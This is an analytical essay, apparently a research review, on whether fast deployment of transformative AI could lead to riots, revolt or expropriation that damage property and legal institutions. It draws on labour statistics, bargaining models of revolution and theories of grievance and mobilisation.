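# Could the rapid deployment of transformative AI provoke violence against property and legal institutions?

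## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. That transformation has not happened, but if it does, it could move income, jobs and ownership from some groups to others faster than people find new work or legislatures write new rules. The question is whether those who lose would turn to violence, and whether that violence would harm not only machines and their owners but also the courts, registries and habits that keep property secure.

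Research on this question is spread across economics, political science, history and law. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal name nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including income distribution, decision-making power and transition dynamics. Political violence is not one of the nine, though it could plausibly result from any of those three.

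### One occupation at two speeds

Customer service representatives answer questions, take orders and process refunds, and many work in call centres. *Customer Service Representatives*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, lists 2,666,000 such jobs in 2025, with median pay of $44,770 a year. It projects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace workers who retire, leave the labour force or move to another occupation. That implies normal turnover of roughly 11 per cent a year.

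Now suppose AI becomes able to do the whole job and employers stop hiring. If people keep leaving at the same rate, about 2.1 million will still be employed after two years and about 260,000 after twenty. The same number of jobs disappears either way, but about eight times as many people are laid off if it happens over two years instead of twenty.

This calculation is rough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations* explains that the agency uses past patterns and traits such as age and education to estimate how many workers will leave an occupation, counting those who move to other occupations as well as those who stop working altogether. Receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks do the most similar work, and if AI eliminates those jobs too, many people will have nowhere to move and will stay until they are dismissed. The slow version would also hurt the young people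 who would have filled those 289,500 openings, a loss the calculation doesn't show.

The agency officially projects a fall of 141,800 jobs, or 5 per cent, over the whole decade to 2035, which matches neither speed. The Daily Herald reported a drop nearly as large, 130,180 jobs, in the single year to May 2025, although that count comes from a different statistical series. Software may not explain the whole drop, because some American work may have moved abroad. Fortune contrasted the 4,000 customer service jobs that the software company Salesforce said it had cut with call-centre employment in the Philippines, which nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025.

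The projection also cannot show which speed is more likely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology's effects on occupations "tend to be gradual, not sudden", and it assumes that progress will continue at its historical pace. It adds that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster, as it would, more or less by definition, with transformative AI.

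### Income, ownership and the labour share

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defining it by its consequences as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) add a stricter test of capability, under which unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. The difference matters here because people lose their jobs when firms use AI, and a system could pass the capability test but remain largely unused while firms reorganise around it.

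Reallocation means a shift of income, jobs, ownership or control of resources from some groups to others. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models one form of it. When AI takes over a task, the worker's pay goes to the AI's owner, and a parameter, λ, sets how ownership of AI labour depends on household wealth. At λ = 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour regardless of wealth. At λ = 1, a household 10 per cent richer than another receives 10 per cent more. The model leaves out negative values of λ, under which poorer households would receive more, and does not specify whether markets or politics determine the division. The question of violence roughly concerns these two omissions, since a tax, a vote and a revolt are all ways to lower λ.

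The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work; the rest goes to owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues show how AI could shrink it. Output in their framework needs physical capital (machines, including computers and robots) and thinking work, S, which people (H) and AI supply together:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work and ω measures how easily AI replaces it. If ω is below zero, AI is a tool that needs a person to use it, so people stay the bottleneck however much AI there is. In the long run they keep all the income that does not go to physical capital. If ω is above zero, AI can do the work alone, and labour's share is proportional to (H/S)^ω. Because AI grows faster than human work, H/S shrinks towards zero, and so does labour's share.

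This result concerns labour's share of output. Wages can rise while that share falls, provided output grows faster than wages, and people whose pay is rising may have little reason to riot. The model also doesn't specify when these changes would happen. It does show that the outcome depends on whether AI complements people or replaces them, and that once AI replaces them, who lives well depends on who owns capital.

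Ownership of capital is very uneven. According to earlier work cited by Growiec and colleagues, the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A person can sell only their own labour, but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs.

Property and legal institutions are the rules, courts, registries and enforcement that settle who owns what and how disputes end. They have not yet settled who owns some of the things AI makes valuable. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, give the examples of online content, urban airspace and genetic material, which AI applications use and to which nobody has very clear title. They expect litigation and regulation, both peaceful means, to resolve the conflicts.

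### Why property rests on expectations

In *A Positive Account of Rights*, Friedman doubts that fear of arrest can fully explain why people respect property, since uniforms and robes confer no magic power on the people who wear them. He imagines a neighbour who proposes to tip his rubbish over the fence every week. Clearing it up would take ten or twenty dollars' worth of the victim's time, and getting the authorities to act could easily cost more. On that calculation the victim should give in, but most people would refuse, and most neighbours know this and never try.

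The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that property rests on a convention that develops slowly as people learn the inconvenience of breaking it. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, asks whether such rules could arise among self-interested people without formal law. Crawford (2022) quotes Sugden's conclusion that a society can have order "without anyone ordering it", through self-reinforcing expectations. For example, I leave your things alone because I expect you to leave mine alone.

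Expectations of this kind can also break down. Suppose a town's police can arrest fifty looters in a night, and the penalty for each is twenty times the value of the loot. If 200 people go out, each runs a one-in-four risk of arrest, so the expected penalty is five times the gain and looting is foolish. If 5,000 go out, the risk is one in a hundred and the expected penalty is a fifth of the gain. The tipping point is 1,000, so people have a reason to join only if they expect more looters than that. A rumour or a highly visible fire can be enough to move the town from one state to the other, even if the law, the police force and people's poverty stay the same.

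Leeson, Coyne and Boettke describe the general mechanism in terms of focal points, features of a situation that everyone notices and expects others to notice. When several stable outcomes are possible, a focal point leads people to expect the same one. Statutes and boundary fences can lead people to expect order, and an unpunished seizure of property could plausibly lead them to expect disorder instead.

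Some experimental evidence supports this, though it concerns how property forms, not how it collapses. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* reports on a laboratory economy where people could specialise, trade and steal from each other at no cost. Property emerged in some groups without outside enforcement, typically where members saw the gains from trade, persuaded the others that everybody would benefit from avoiding theft, and visibly kept their word. Optional private protection made outcomes worse on average. These were small groups starting from nothing, so they differ greatly from a country with land registries.

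The convention account also explains property such as garden fences better than it explains shares in an AI company, which exist only because a register records them and a court will enforce them. Most of the wealth that AI creates is of this second kind, so it is fairly safe from looters but rather exposed to a government that decides to rewrite the register.

### What could happen, and who might do it

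Violent backlash means force, or credible threats of force, against the people, equipment or institutions that attackers blame for a change. It does not include votes, lawsuits, strikes or peaceful protest. The term covers outcomes that differ so much in scale that using one word for all of them would be misleading.

| Outcome | What happens | State of property law |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and sabotage | People menace officials or owners, or damage equipment and buildings | Holds; the acts are ordinary crimes |
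| Attacks on persons | Somebody injures or tries to kill an executive, researcher or official | Holds |
| Riots | Crowds destroy or loot for hours or days | Fails locally and briefly |
| Mass uprising | A large part of the population uses sustained force against the government or the distribution of wealth | In dispute across the country |
| Expropriation by the state | A government takes assets without the owners' consent, with or without legal form | Owners change; courts may go on working |
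| Collapse of legal order | Courts, registries and police no longer settle who owns what | Gone |

The order reflects how much damage each does to the legal system, and events need not follow it. A parliament can nationalise an industry without a riot beforehand, and a country can have years of sabotage that never escalates.

Recent opposition to AI, including the AI-related attacks of April 2026, sits at the lower end. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local American officials and arrests of residents at public meetings; only the threats count as backlash in the sense above. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested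 after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, Amsterdam police arrested 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespass at a construction site that was also damaged.

The motives behind these incidents vary more than the acts themselves. The Amsterdam protest was about fossil-fuel generators and a crowded power grid, while Wilkins connects the laboratory attack with fear of an AI doomsday. Neither has much to do with lost wages, so counting such incidents is a poor way to measure anger about reallocation and a worse way to estimate the odds of an uprising.

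Displaced workers come to mind first as possible attackers, partly because of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) outlines a modern version in which people who have lost jobs or autonomy to AI form a bloc of "anti-AI radicals" opposed to those who profit from it. In this conceptual argument, the bloc forms if redistribution, protected roles or similar measures fail to address the harm.

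Frustrated elites are another possible source of violence. Beraja and Yuchtman note that generative AI threatens well-paid cognitive work, whereas industrial robots displaced workers on middling and low pay, and that well-paid workers have more political power in practice. They therefore predict stronger pressure for policy, but do not predict violence. People who can get a law passed seldom need violence, but lawyers and programmers who tried politics and failed would bring money and organisation to a movement that lacked both.

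Governments defend property but can also attack it, and fast technological progress may tempt them to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that rapid technological change gives political elites a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. The last possible source of such attacks is AI itself. Growiec and colleagues allow for an economy partly controlled by autonomous systems, and they observe that whether foreigners or machines collect the gains makes no difference to inequality among a country's people. The distinction matters legally, however, because a foreign owner, unlike a machine, can be a party in court.

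### The claim in four links

The worry is that AI will rapidly shift income and ownership, that many people will lose out and receive no compensation, that they will turn to force rather than voting or accepting their losses, and that this force will damage property and legal institutions. Each step needs a different kind of evidence.

Employment statistics, adoption data and economic models can help answer whether reallocation will be fast. The historical record supports the Bureau of Labor Statistics' view that it will be gradual. But AI might speed up its own development. If it does, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generations of progress could fit into short periods while regulators, legislatures and courts fall behind. Nobody can test this claim on past technologies.

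How many people lose, and whether they are compensated, depends on ordinary turnover, who owns capital, and tax and welfare policy. This part of the chain is the most open to deliberate choice. Growiec and colleagues conclude that broad public ownership of capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes, could lastingly reduce inequality even after full automation, so long as the AI is aligned with human aims. Models of bargaining between rich and poor can help assess whether the owners of capital would agree to either policy.

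The argument needs the most support for the step from loss to violence, because many people lose jobs and very few of them attack anything. Theories of grievance and mobilisation, surveys, experiments, statistical studies of past economic shocks and the history of machine-breaking are all relevant to this step. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive breeds desperation, which would make the industry's own marketing a cause. But AI may also make revolt harder. Beraja and Yuchtman cite findings that Chinese police buy surveillance AI after episodes of unrest and that the purchases make further unrest less likely.

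The evidence on damage to institutions comes from legal analysis and from past changes of property regimes. Some of those changes were gradual reforms made through existing legal procedures, and others were ruptures, which break those procedures and usually involve force. Violence can leave the law unaffected, or it can frighten legislators into reform, so that institutions change without a rupture.

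A chain like this is less likely than any of its parts. If each link had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. But the links share a cause, which is speed. Faster deployment increases the number of job losses that staff turnover cannot absorb, shortens the time for arranging compensation and gives courts less chance to adapt, so if AI moves very fast, several links become more likely together. This is the case for staged deployment, which means releasing or adopting AI in steps, each conditional on stated tests, so that institutions can adjust in between. In the call-centre example, staging would stretch the change from two years to nearer twenty. It would not by itself compensate anyone who still lost a job, or restrain a government that wanted the assets.

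## Bargaining models of redistribution and revolt

Fighting over wealth destroys some of it, so there is usually a payment that would leave both the owners of capital and everyone else better off than a revolt would. Economists who model revolt have to explain why the owners sometimes fail to make that payment. In an influential paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue that the rich can often afford to pay, but the poor have good reason to doubt that the payments will last.

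### When revolt pays

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, teaches a simple version of the model. A rich minority holds power and receives a share θ of national income, which leaves 1 − θ for the poor majority. If the poor revolt they always win, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of what the economy can produce. The poor divide the rest among themselves and the rich get nothing. Revolt therefore pays the majority when

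1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > μ.

The revolution constraint is the condition under which the majority gains more from revolting than from accepting the present distribution of income. If a revolt would destroy half the economy, the rich can take up to half of all income without provoking one.

Suppose that μ is 0.5 and that AI raises θ from 0.6 to 0.9. Before the rise, the poor have 0.4 of national income and could get 0.5 by revolting, so a transfer of 0.1 is enough to prevent a revolt. After the rise, they have 0.1 and could still get 0.5, so the transfer has to be 0.4. The rich keep 0.5 in both cases, which is the share that a revolt would destroy. Once θ has passed μ, the rich gain nothing from a further rise in their share before tax.

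Acemoglu assumes that the government raises the money with a flat tax and pays everyone the same amount, including the rich. If the rich are a tenth of the population and collecting the tax costs nothing, the two transfers need tax rates of 20 and 50 per cent. In the model, collection costs rise faster than the tax rate, so the second transfer is harder to arrange than these figures suggest.

Real revolts often fail. If failure leaves the poor with nothing, then at θ = 0.6 they gain from revolt on average only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. At θ = 0.9 they have less to lose, so the chance only has to be above 20 per cent.

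The condition does not depend on the size of the economy. If AI doubles everyone's income, it also doubles what the poor could seize, so they are as tempted as before. This is probably too pessimistic, since a person who lives comfortably may not risk prison to live twice as well.

### Promises that the rich cannot keep

The calculation so far treats the transfer as permanent. But people can organise a revolt only occasionally, and in Acemoglu's dynamic version of the model the threat appears each year with probability q. In the other years nobody can revolt, so the rich set taxes at zero. The poor know this when they decide whether to accept an offer. This is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once power has shifted.

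If the rich pay a transfer T only in years of threat, it is worth the same to the poor as a steady payment of

(1 − β(1 − q)) × T

a year, where β is the weight they put on next year's income relative to this year's. Take β = 0.95 and a threat in one year out of five. The multiplier is then 0.24. At θ = 0.6 the poor need the equivalent of 0.1 a year, so the rich must hand over 0.42 of national income in each year of threat, which they could just about manage out of their 0.6. At θ = 0.9 they would have to hand over 1.67 times national income, which is impossible. The poor revolt at the first opportunity, even though a steady 0.4 a year would have satisfied them and left the rich with half of everything.

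Frequent threats of revolt make peace easier to keep. A majority that can organise often can expect frequent payments, so it has less reason to revolt at any one opportunity. At θ = 0.9, the threat would have to return in more than four years out of ten for payments in those years alone to prevent revolt, even if the rich gave up all their income each time.

The rich might also pay something in quiet years because they fear what would happen the next time the poor could organise. Acemoglu finds that this prevents some revolts but not all of them. It would be enough in the example, where paying a steady 0.4 a year leaves the rich with half of national income indefinitely. At β = 0.95, that is worth 10 times annual national income to them. If they stop paying, they keep 0.9 only until the next threat, which is worth 3.75 times annual national income. But if the threat came just once in thirty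 years, stopping would be worth about 11 times, and the poor would have no reason to believe a promise to keep paying.

Extending the vote is a stronger guarantee because it replaces the temporary power of a crowd with the lasting power of a majority at elections. That majority will tax the rich every year. This costs the rich more than occasional concessions do, so in the model they agree to extend the vote only when the poor would not believe a promise of concessions.

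Elites can also repress. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu 2024), an earlier version of the same lecture, adds a cost of repression, κ, as a share of income. The rich compare this with what redistribution would cost them. On the simple figures above, they would spend up to 17 per cent of their income on repression at θ = 0.6 and up to 44 per cent at θ = 0.9. High inequality therefore makes democracy less likely, even though it also makes revolt more tempting, and in the model elites extend the vote mainly at intermediate levels of inequality. Acemoglu describes some of the evidence as consistent with a link between unrest and reform. Historians and economists have tested that link closely on England's Reform Act of 1832.

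Most rich countries extended the vote long ago, so the main question there is whether votes still control the distribution of income. The same lecture covers a model of landowning elites who spend money to get their way despite elections. In its basic form, elites spend just enough more under democracy to cancel the voters' advantage, so they win as often as they would without elections. They win more often if the stakes are higher or if there are fewer of them, because each then gains more from winning. Very profitable AI in the hands of a few firms would meet both conditions. But if democracy limits what money can buy, elites win less often than they would under dictatorship.

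### Why the speed of change matters

Powell (2004) found that bargaining breaks down in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states for the same basic reason as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. One side is strong now but expects to be weak later, and the other side cannot commit to treating it generously once in charge.

In a two-year example, workers and owners divide a pie worth 1 each year and care equally about both years. Either side can fight, which destroys a tenth of whatever remains and gives the winner the rest. The workers have a 0.8 chance of winning this year but only 0.1 next year.

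If the workers fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, the owners can give them at most the whole pie this year, which is worth 1. Next year the workers could get only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by fighting, so the owners will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.09, and the workers fight. If their chance of winning next year were 0.6 instead of 0.1, fighting then would get them 0.54. Peace would be worth up to 1.54, so the owners could buy them off.

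Even in the first case, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. The workers would settle for 1.44 in total, which leaves the owners 0.56, while fighting gives the owners an expected 0.36. But the deal requires the owners to pay 0.44 next year, when the workers can no longer extract more than 0.09. The example assumes that the owners make a final offer next year and keep the savings from avoiding a fight. If the workers got those savings instead, they would get 1.19 from peace, which is still less than 1.44.

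Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining side could secure, and B the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

βM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left-hand term is the rising side's gain in power over one period, and the right-hand term is the surplus from peace, meaning what a fight would waste. In the example, the owners' prospects from fighting rise from 0.36 to 0.81, a gain of 0.45, while a fight would waste only 0.2.

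For patient rivals with a long future ahead, Powell's condition reduces to a limit on how much the stronger side's chance of winning can fall per period. If fighting destroys a tenth of the total, that limit is about 11 percentage points, and the stronger side will fight rather than accept a larger fall. A fall of 70 points in one period exceeds the limit, but the same fall spread evenly over ten periods does not. The limit is higher in the two-year example because this year's pie is half of the total. Slowing the change can therefore keep the peace even though the workers end up just as weak. This is a reason to want staged deployment, but peace would not show that the outcome was fair.

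The condition also implies that violence could come early. Workers in the example fight because of what they expect to lose, while they still have their share of the pie. People have a motive to act before mass unemployment arrives if they see that AI is about to make them powerless. Otherwise, they may miss their chance to fight.

Owners who cannot make credible promises could hand over assets instead. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that land and educational reform can consolidate both democratic and undemocratic governments. The modern equivalent might be giving workers shares in AI companies, which would provide next year's 0.44 in advance. This works only if courts will still enforce workers' ownership of the shares when the workers are weak.

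### Wages and the temptation to steal

Theft, unlike revolution, doesn't require millions of people to act together. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) starts from a single worker who chooses between earning a wage and taking other people's property. The model economy has a capital-intensive industry, a labour-intensive industry, and an appropriation activity that uses only labour. Appropriation covers everything from stealing car stereos to joining a guerrilla army.

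If L_A workers turn to appropriation, they seize a fraction A(L_A) of everything the economy produces. More of them seize more in total but less each, because they get in one another's way. Workers switch until both choices pay the same:

A(L_A) / L_A × total income = (1 − A(L_A)) × wage.

The left side of the equation is what one appropriator takes, and the right side is a wage after losses to theft. The equation implies that, for a given workforce and capital stock, the amount of conflict depends only on the return to capital relative to the wage.

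Suppose the price of the capital-intensive product rises. The industry that makes it expands and draws workers and machines from the other industry. But the shrinking industry releases more workers per machine than the growing one needs, so wages fall. People then have more to steal and earn less from honest work. With the production and theft functions from one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, a price rise of about 10 per cent can increase the number of appropriators from 10 to 30 in every 100 workers, and the share of output they seize from 6 to 17 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real economy, but they show that a modest boom can greatly increase conflict.

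Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect, even if it isn't designed to save labour. In another of their examples, a 5 per cent improvement in productivity raises total output, but larger improvements lower it because so many people leave productive work. If the improvement is large enough, the owners of capital are worse off too. Wage subsidies and progress in the labour-intensive industry both reduce conflict. Studies of coffee and oil prices in Colombia found a pattern that fits the theory.

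A lump sum paid to everyone can prevent a revolution in Acemoglu's model, but it does not reduce appropriation in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's, because people receive it whether or not they steal. A basic income might therefore satisfy a majority that was considering revolt without changing anyone's incentive to steal. A wage subsidy avoids this problem, but only while there are jobs to subsidise.

### What AI would do to the parameters

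None of these models includes AI, and its effect is easier to guess for some of their parameters than for others. The table assumes that AI replaces workers. Several of the entries would reverse if AI instead worked as a tool and raised wages.

| Parameter | Probable effect of AI | Consequence in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the rich (θ) | Rises, unless ownership spreads | Revolt pays more |
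| Share that revolt destroys (μ) | Unclear | Revolt pays less if μ rises |
| How often the majority can organise (q) | Probably falls | Fewer chances to revolt, but weaker promises |
| Cost of repression (κ) | Probably falls | Fewer revolts and fewer concessions |
| Speed at which power shifts | Rises with the speed of deployment | Bargains fail more easily |
| Return to capital relative to wages | Rises | More theft and looting |

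The share that revolt destroys is the hardest to judge. Data centres are expensive and easy to wreck, and replacing their chips could take years, so rebels might find little left to divide. They would have even less to seize in a country whose AI runs on servers abroad. But revolutions also reduce output because managers and engineers flee or stop cooperating. AI that can run a firm without them would keep doing so for whoever controlled it, which makes an automated economy more attractive to seize, for an ambitious president or general at least as much as for a crowd.

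Repression has usually required large numbers of soldiers and police, whom a government must pay and who may refuse to shoot. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would reduce the wage bill and the risk of refusal. The Chinese police purchases that Beraja and Yuchtman describe suggest that the wage bill is already falling. AI could also favour repression by raising θ, which increases what the rich are willing to spend on avoiding redistribution.

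These models leave out strikes, although strikes are the main way workers impose costs on owners without violence. A strike's power depends on how much output stops when people stay at home. A general strike is an emergency if people do 60 per cent of a country's work, but owners can wait it out if machines can do all but 5 per cent. Without effective strikes, workers would be weaker but no more satisfied, and votes and force would be their main remaining sources of pressure.

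Before that happens, workers are in the same position as the declining side in Powell's model, because they have leverage now that they may later lose. They could use it early without violence, by striking for ownership stakes or legal guarantees while employers still need them. A deal that gave them either would address the commitment problem directly.

### Why revolutions stay rare

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, offers a formal explanation of why there are so few revolutions if inequality makes revolt profitable. In its model, elites raise redistribution just far enough that people no longer gain by revolting. Revolt stays "off the equilibrium path", the game theorists' term for something that would happen only if somebody departed from their best strategy. The threat of revolt still affects how much elites redistribute, just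 as the possibility of a strike affects a pay settlement even if nobody strikes.

Governments have a lot of room for such adjustments. Ova cites OECD figures for 2019 in which the United States and Finland had almost the same Gini coefficient before taxes and transfers (0.505 and 0.512), but not afterwards (0.395 and 0.273). Ova acknowledges that differences in pensions and employment affect the comparison before taxes and transfers, but the gap in disposable income inequality is large.

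Ova also explains why individuals hold back. A person who joins a revolt risks losing a home or pension for a prize that he will receive anyway if others succeed. People judge their income against what they are used to, so a sudden loss can make them reckless, but they also get used to losses. The period during which they might revolt lasts roughly

(1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the loss, ε the smallest loss that would move anyone to revolt, and γ the share of the gap between their accustomed and actual income that people close each year. For a loss eight times the threshold, this gives about four to nine years. The estimates of γ come from surveys of happiness, and whether they apply to rebellion is uncertain.

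Ova concludes from this that a slow decline never produces a revolutionary moment if each year's loss stays below the threshold. The paper's rule for adjustment does not quite support that, because people carry over part of last year's gap. If they close 30 per cent of the gap each year, annual losses of half the threshold will push it past the threshold by the third year. At that rate, annual losses would have to stay below 30 per cent of the threshold to be safe. Gradual change therefore reduces the risk, but it has to be considerably more gradual than Ova suggests.

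The argument fails if governments can't or won't redistribute. Ova calls this a jam, and lists sovereign default and an autocrat's codified refusal among the causes. Ova scores seven crises between 2019 and 2024 and counts Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Lebanon as jams. Mass protest changed the regime in the first two, but this is weak evidence because Ova wrote the scoring rule after the events. Ova also drops the prediction of stability if the wealthy capture the state and redistribution stops responding to threats. Concentrated ownership of AI might produce that situation.

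Ova claims that the price mechanism will survive. A country could suffer riots, assassinations and a coup, and its government could nationalise the AI industry, without contradicting the theorem, as long as markets kept setting prices. The theorem therefore offers limited reassurance about the safety of property and courts.

### Where the assumptions give way

Ova concedes that a model in which elites always offer exactly enough cannot predict the revolts that do occur, and suggests making elites unsure what the majority will accept. In the earlier case where θ is 0.9, for example, the rich might not know whether a revolt would destroy 0.5 or 0.7 of the economy. A transfer of 0.4 prevents a revolt in either case and leaves them 0.5. A transfer of 0.2 leaves them 0.7, but prevents a revolt only if it would destroy 0.7 of the economy. If they think that is 80 per cent likely, the smaller offer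 gives them an expected 0.56, so they will make it and accept a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

Nobody knows how much of an AI economy would survive a revolt or how well automated policing would work, so such misjudgements seem quite likely. But Powell notes that misjudgement explains the start of many wars better than their persistence, because after a few years each side usually has an accurate idea of what the other can do.

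The assumption of two unified classes is weaker. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman attribute fewer than a third of reversions from democracy to distributive conflict between elites and masses. Some economists explain the spread of the vote without any threat of revolt. Acemoglu's lecture mentions one theory in which elites wanted to reduce costly patronage and another in which they profited from a better educated workforce, a motive that would disappear if AI did the work.

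AI is unlikely to divide people neatly into rich and poor. A dismissed programmer may own shares through a pension fund, while a factory owner may go bankrupt because a competitor automates faster. These mixed interests make a mass uprising harder to organise, but they also make a settlement harder to negotiate, because no one group can accept it on behalf of everyone who loses out.

The most doubtful assumption is that the majority can act together. Acemoglu assumes that the poor share the gains from revolt equally and sets aside the incentive to stay at home while others take the risks. In a country of ten million potential rebels, a person who joins the revolt has almost no effect on the outcome but greatly increases his own chance of being shot. A revolution may therefore never start, even if θ is far above μ. Individuals and small groups have less trouble with this. A looter keeps what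 he takes, a saboteur doesn't need a crowd, and a few officers planning a coup can agree in advance on how to divide the proceeds.

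## Theories of grievance and mobilisation

Losing a job rarely leads people to attack anyone, and most rioters take part when they could have stayed safely at home. The bargaining models explain both facts through incentives. Sociologists and historians have more often asked what makes a loss feel like an injustice and what allows people who share that feeling to act together. Their answers lead to different predictions about whether AI will provoke violence, and some of these are reassuring.

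### Expectations and disappointment

Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) explains political violence by relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they get. The gap can open when incomes fall while expectations stay the same, when expectations rise while incomes stand still, or when both rise until incomes suddenly drop. Fast AI change could produce all three at once. A clerk might lose her job, a nurse might hear promises of abundance but get no pay rise, and a programmer's salary might collapse after ten years of growth. Gurr argued that anger leads to political violence only if people also blame the political system, believe that force is justified and expect it to achieve something.

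James Davies's J-curve theory, published in 1962, concentrates on the third pattern. According to the theory, revolution is most likely when a long improvement gives way to a short, sharp reversal, because expectations keep rising after incomes have turned down. Suppose a worker's income grows by 3 per cent a year for ten years, from 100 to 134, and she expects 138 next year. If it falls by a tenth instead, she gets 121. She feels worse off, even though she earns 21 more than when she started, because her income is about 17 below what she expected. The theory implies that AI is most dangerous if it first raises people's pay and then replaces them, and that the anger will be greatest in occupations that have recently done well.

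Both theories have difficulty explaining cases in which no revolt occurs. The United States had one of the sharpest economic reversals on record after 1929 but no revolution. David Snyder and Charles Tilly (1972) compared collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 with prices and industrial output, and found that hardship did not predict the violence. Expectations are also hard to measure, so it is tempting to infer them from the revolt they are supposed to explain.

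*The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) offers a reason why inequality can grow for years without trouble. Hirschman imagines a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, he cheers up because he takes it as a sign that the jam is clearing. If only the other lane keeps moving, the wait alone eventually makes him angry. He suspects that somebody is cheating and becomes willing to break the rules himself.

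Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and its relevance for China* (2018) applies the tunnel effect to China, where people generally seemed satisfied with rising inequality, though nobody knew how long that would last. Hirschman was thinking of what he called development disasters. Unassuming Economist's *Remembering Albert Hirschman's Tunnel Effect* lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Brazil and Mexico among his examples of countries where people who had not gained from growth had come to doubt that they ever would.

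The tunnel effect depends on people seeing others' success as a sign that their own prospects will improve. An unemployed man could once take a boom in car manufacturing as a sign that factories might soon be hiring. A boom in AI that replaces labour gives workers no such reason for hope, and may mean that their own jobs will go next. Their tolerance of inequality could therefore end much sooner than it did in earlier periods of growth, unless they own shares or receive payments that rise with AI profits. A government could also mistake this temporary tolerance for consent.

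### Broken obligations

E. P. Thompson showed in 1971 that food rioters in eighteenth-century England were often disciplined. They would seize grain, sell it at what they considered a fair price and give the money to the owner. They were enforcing a rule the authorities had once enforced, that dealers should not profit from scarcity. Thompson called the customary rights and duties behind such actions a moral economy.

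James Scott's *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) similarly found that peasants in colonial Burma and Vietnam judged a landlord less by how much he took than by whether he left them enough to live on. Suppose a family needs 50 sacks of rice a year and harvests 100 in a normal year but only 60 in one year out of five. One landlord takes 40 sacks in normal years and 10 in bad ones. Another always takes 30. The second takes less on average (30 sacks against 34), but in a bad year he leaves the family 20 sacks short of what it needs, and on Scott's account he is the one who provokes a rebellion.

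Scott's theory differs from the bargaining models, which depend on the majority's share of income rather than its absolute level. If Scott is right, a dependable minimum income would do more to prevent violence than one would expect from its cost as a share of national income. The danger would come from fixed claims, such as rents and mortgage payments that stay the same when wages disappear. Samuel Popkin replied in 1979 that peasants calculated their own advantage like anyone else and that Scott had idealised the village. But people who calculate their own advantage can still care more about avoiding ruin than about average income.

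Thompson's argument also implies that anger will follow particular breaches of accepted rules. A firm that sacks the people whose recorded work trained its AI may provoke more anger than one that dismisses the same number because customers have gone elsewhere. Eighteenth-century crowds could appeal to old statutes and customs on the sale of grain, but no comparable custom yet exists for AI, so it is harder to say what modern workers think their employers owe them.

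### Organisation and opportunity

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that grievances are too common to explain when movements arise. In their theory of resource mobilisation, movements also need money, staff, meeting places and skilled organisers, which are scarcer, and sympathisers who have suffered no loss themselves provide much of this support. Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) added political opportunity, the chance that authorities will give way, split or fail to suppress protest. He also observed that much collective violence begins when police or troops confront people who had been protesting peacefully.

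On this view, job losses alone would produce little collective action. Dismissed call-centre workers lose their workplace, their colleagues and possibly their union, which makes them less able to organise just when their grievance is greatest. Violence is still possible, because angry workers without a union have no organisation to negotiate for them or discipline them. The theory therefore predicts fewer uprisings, but it gives much less reason to expect fewer isolated attacks.

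Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) puts even less weight on popular anger. She argued that revolution became possible in France, Russia and China because military competition and lack of money had crippled the state, and because peasants had enough local solidarity to take advantage of this. AI could similarly weaken a state that relied mostly on taxing wages and failed to shift to taxing capital. AI could also strengthen a state by raising output or automating policing. Two countries with equal unemployment might therefore face very different risks.

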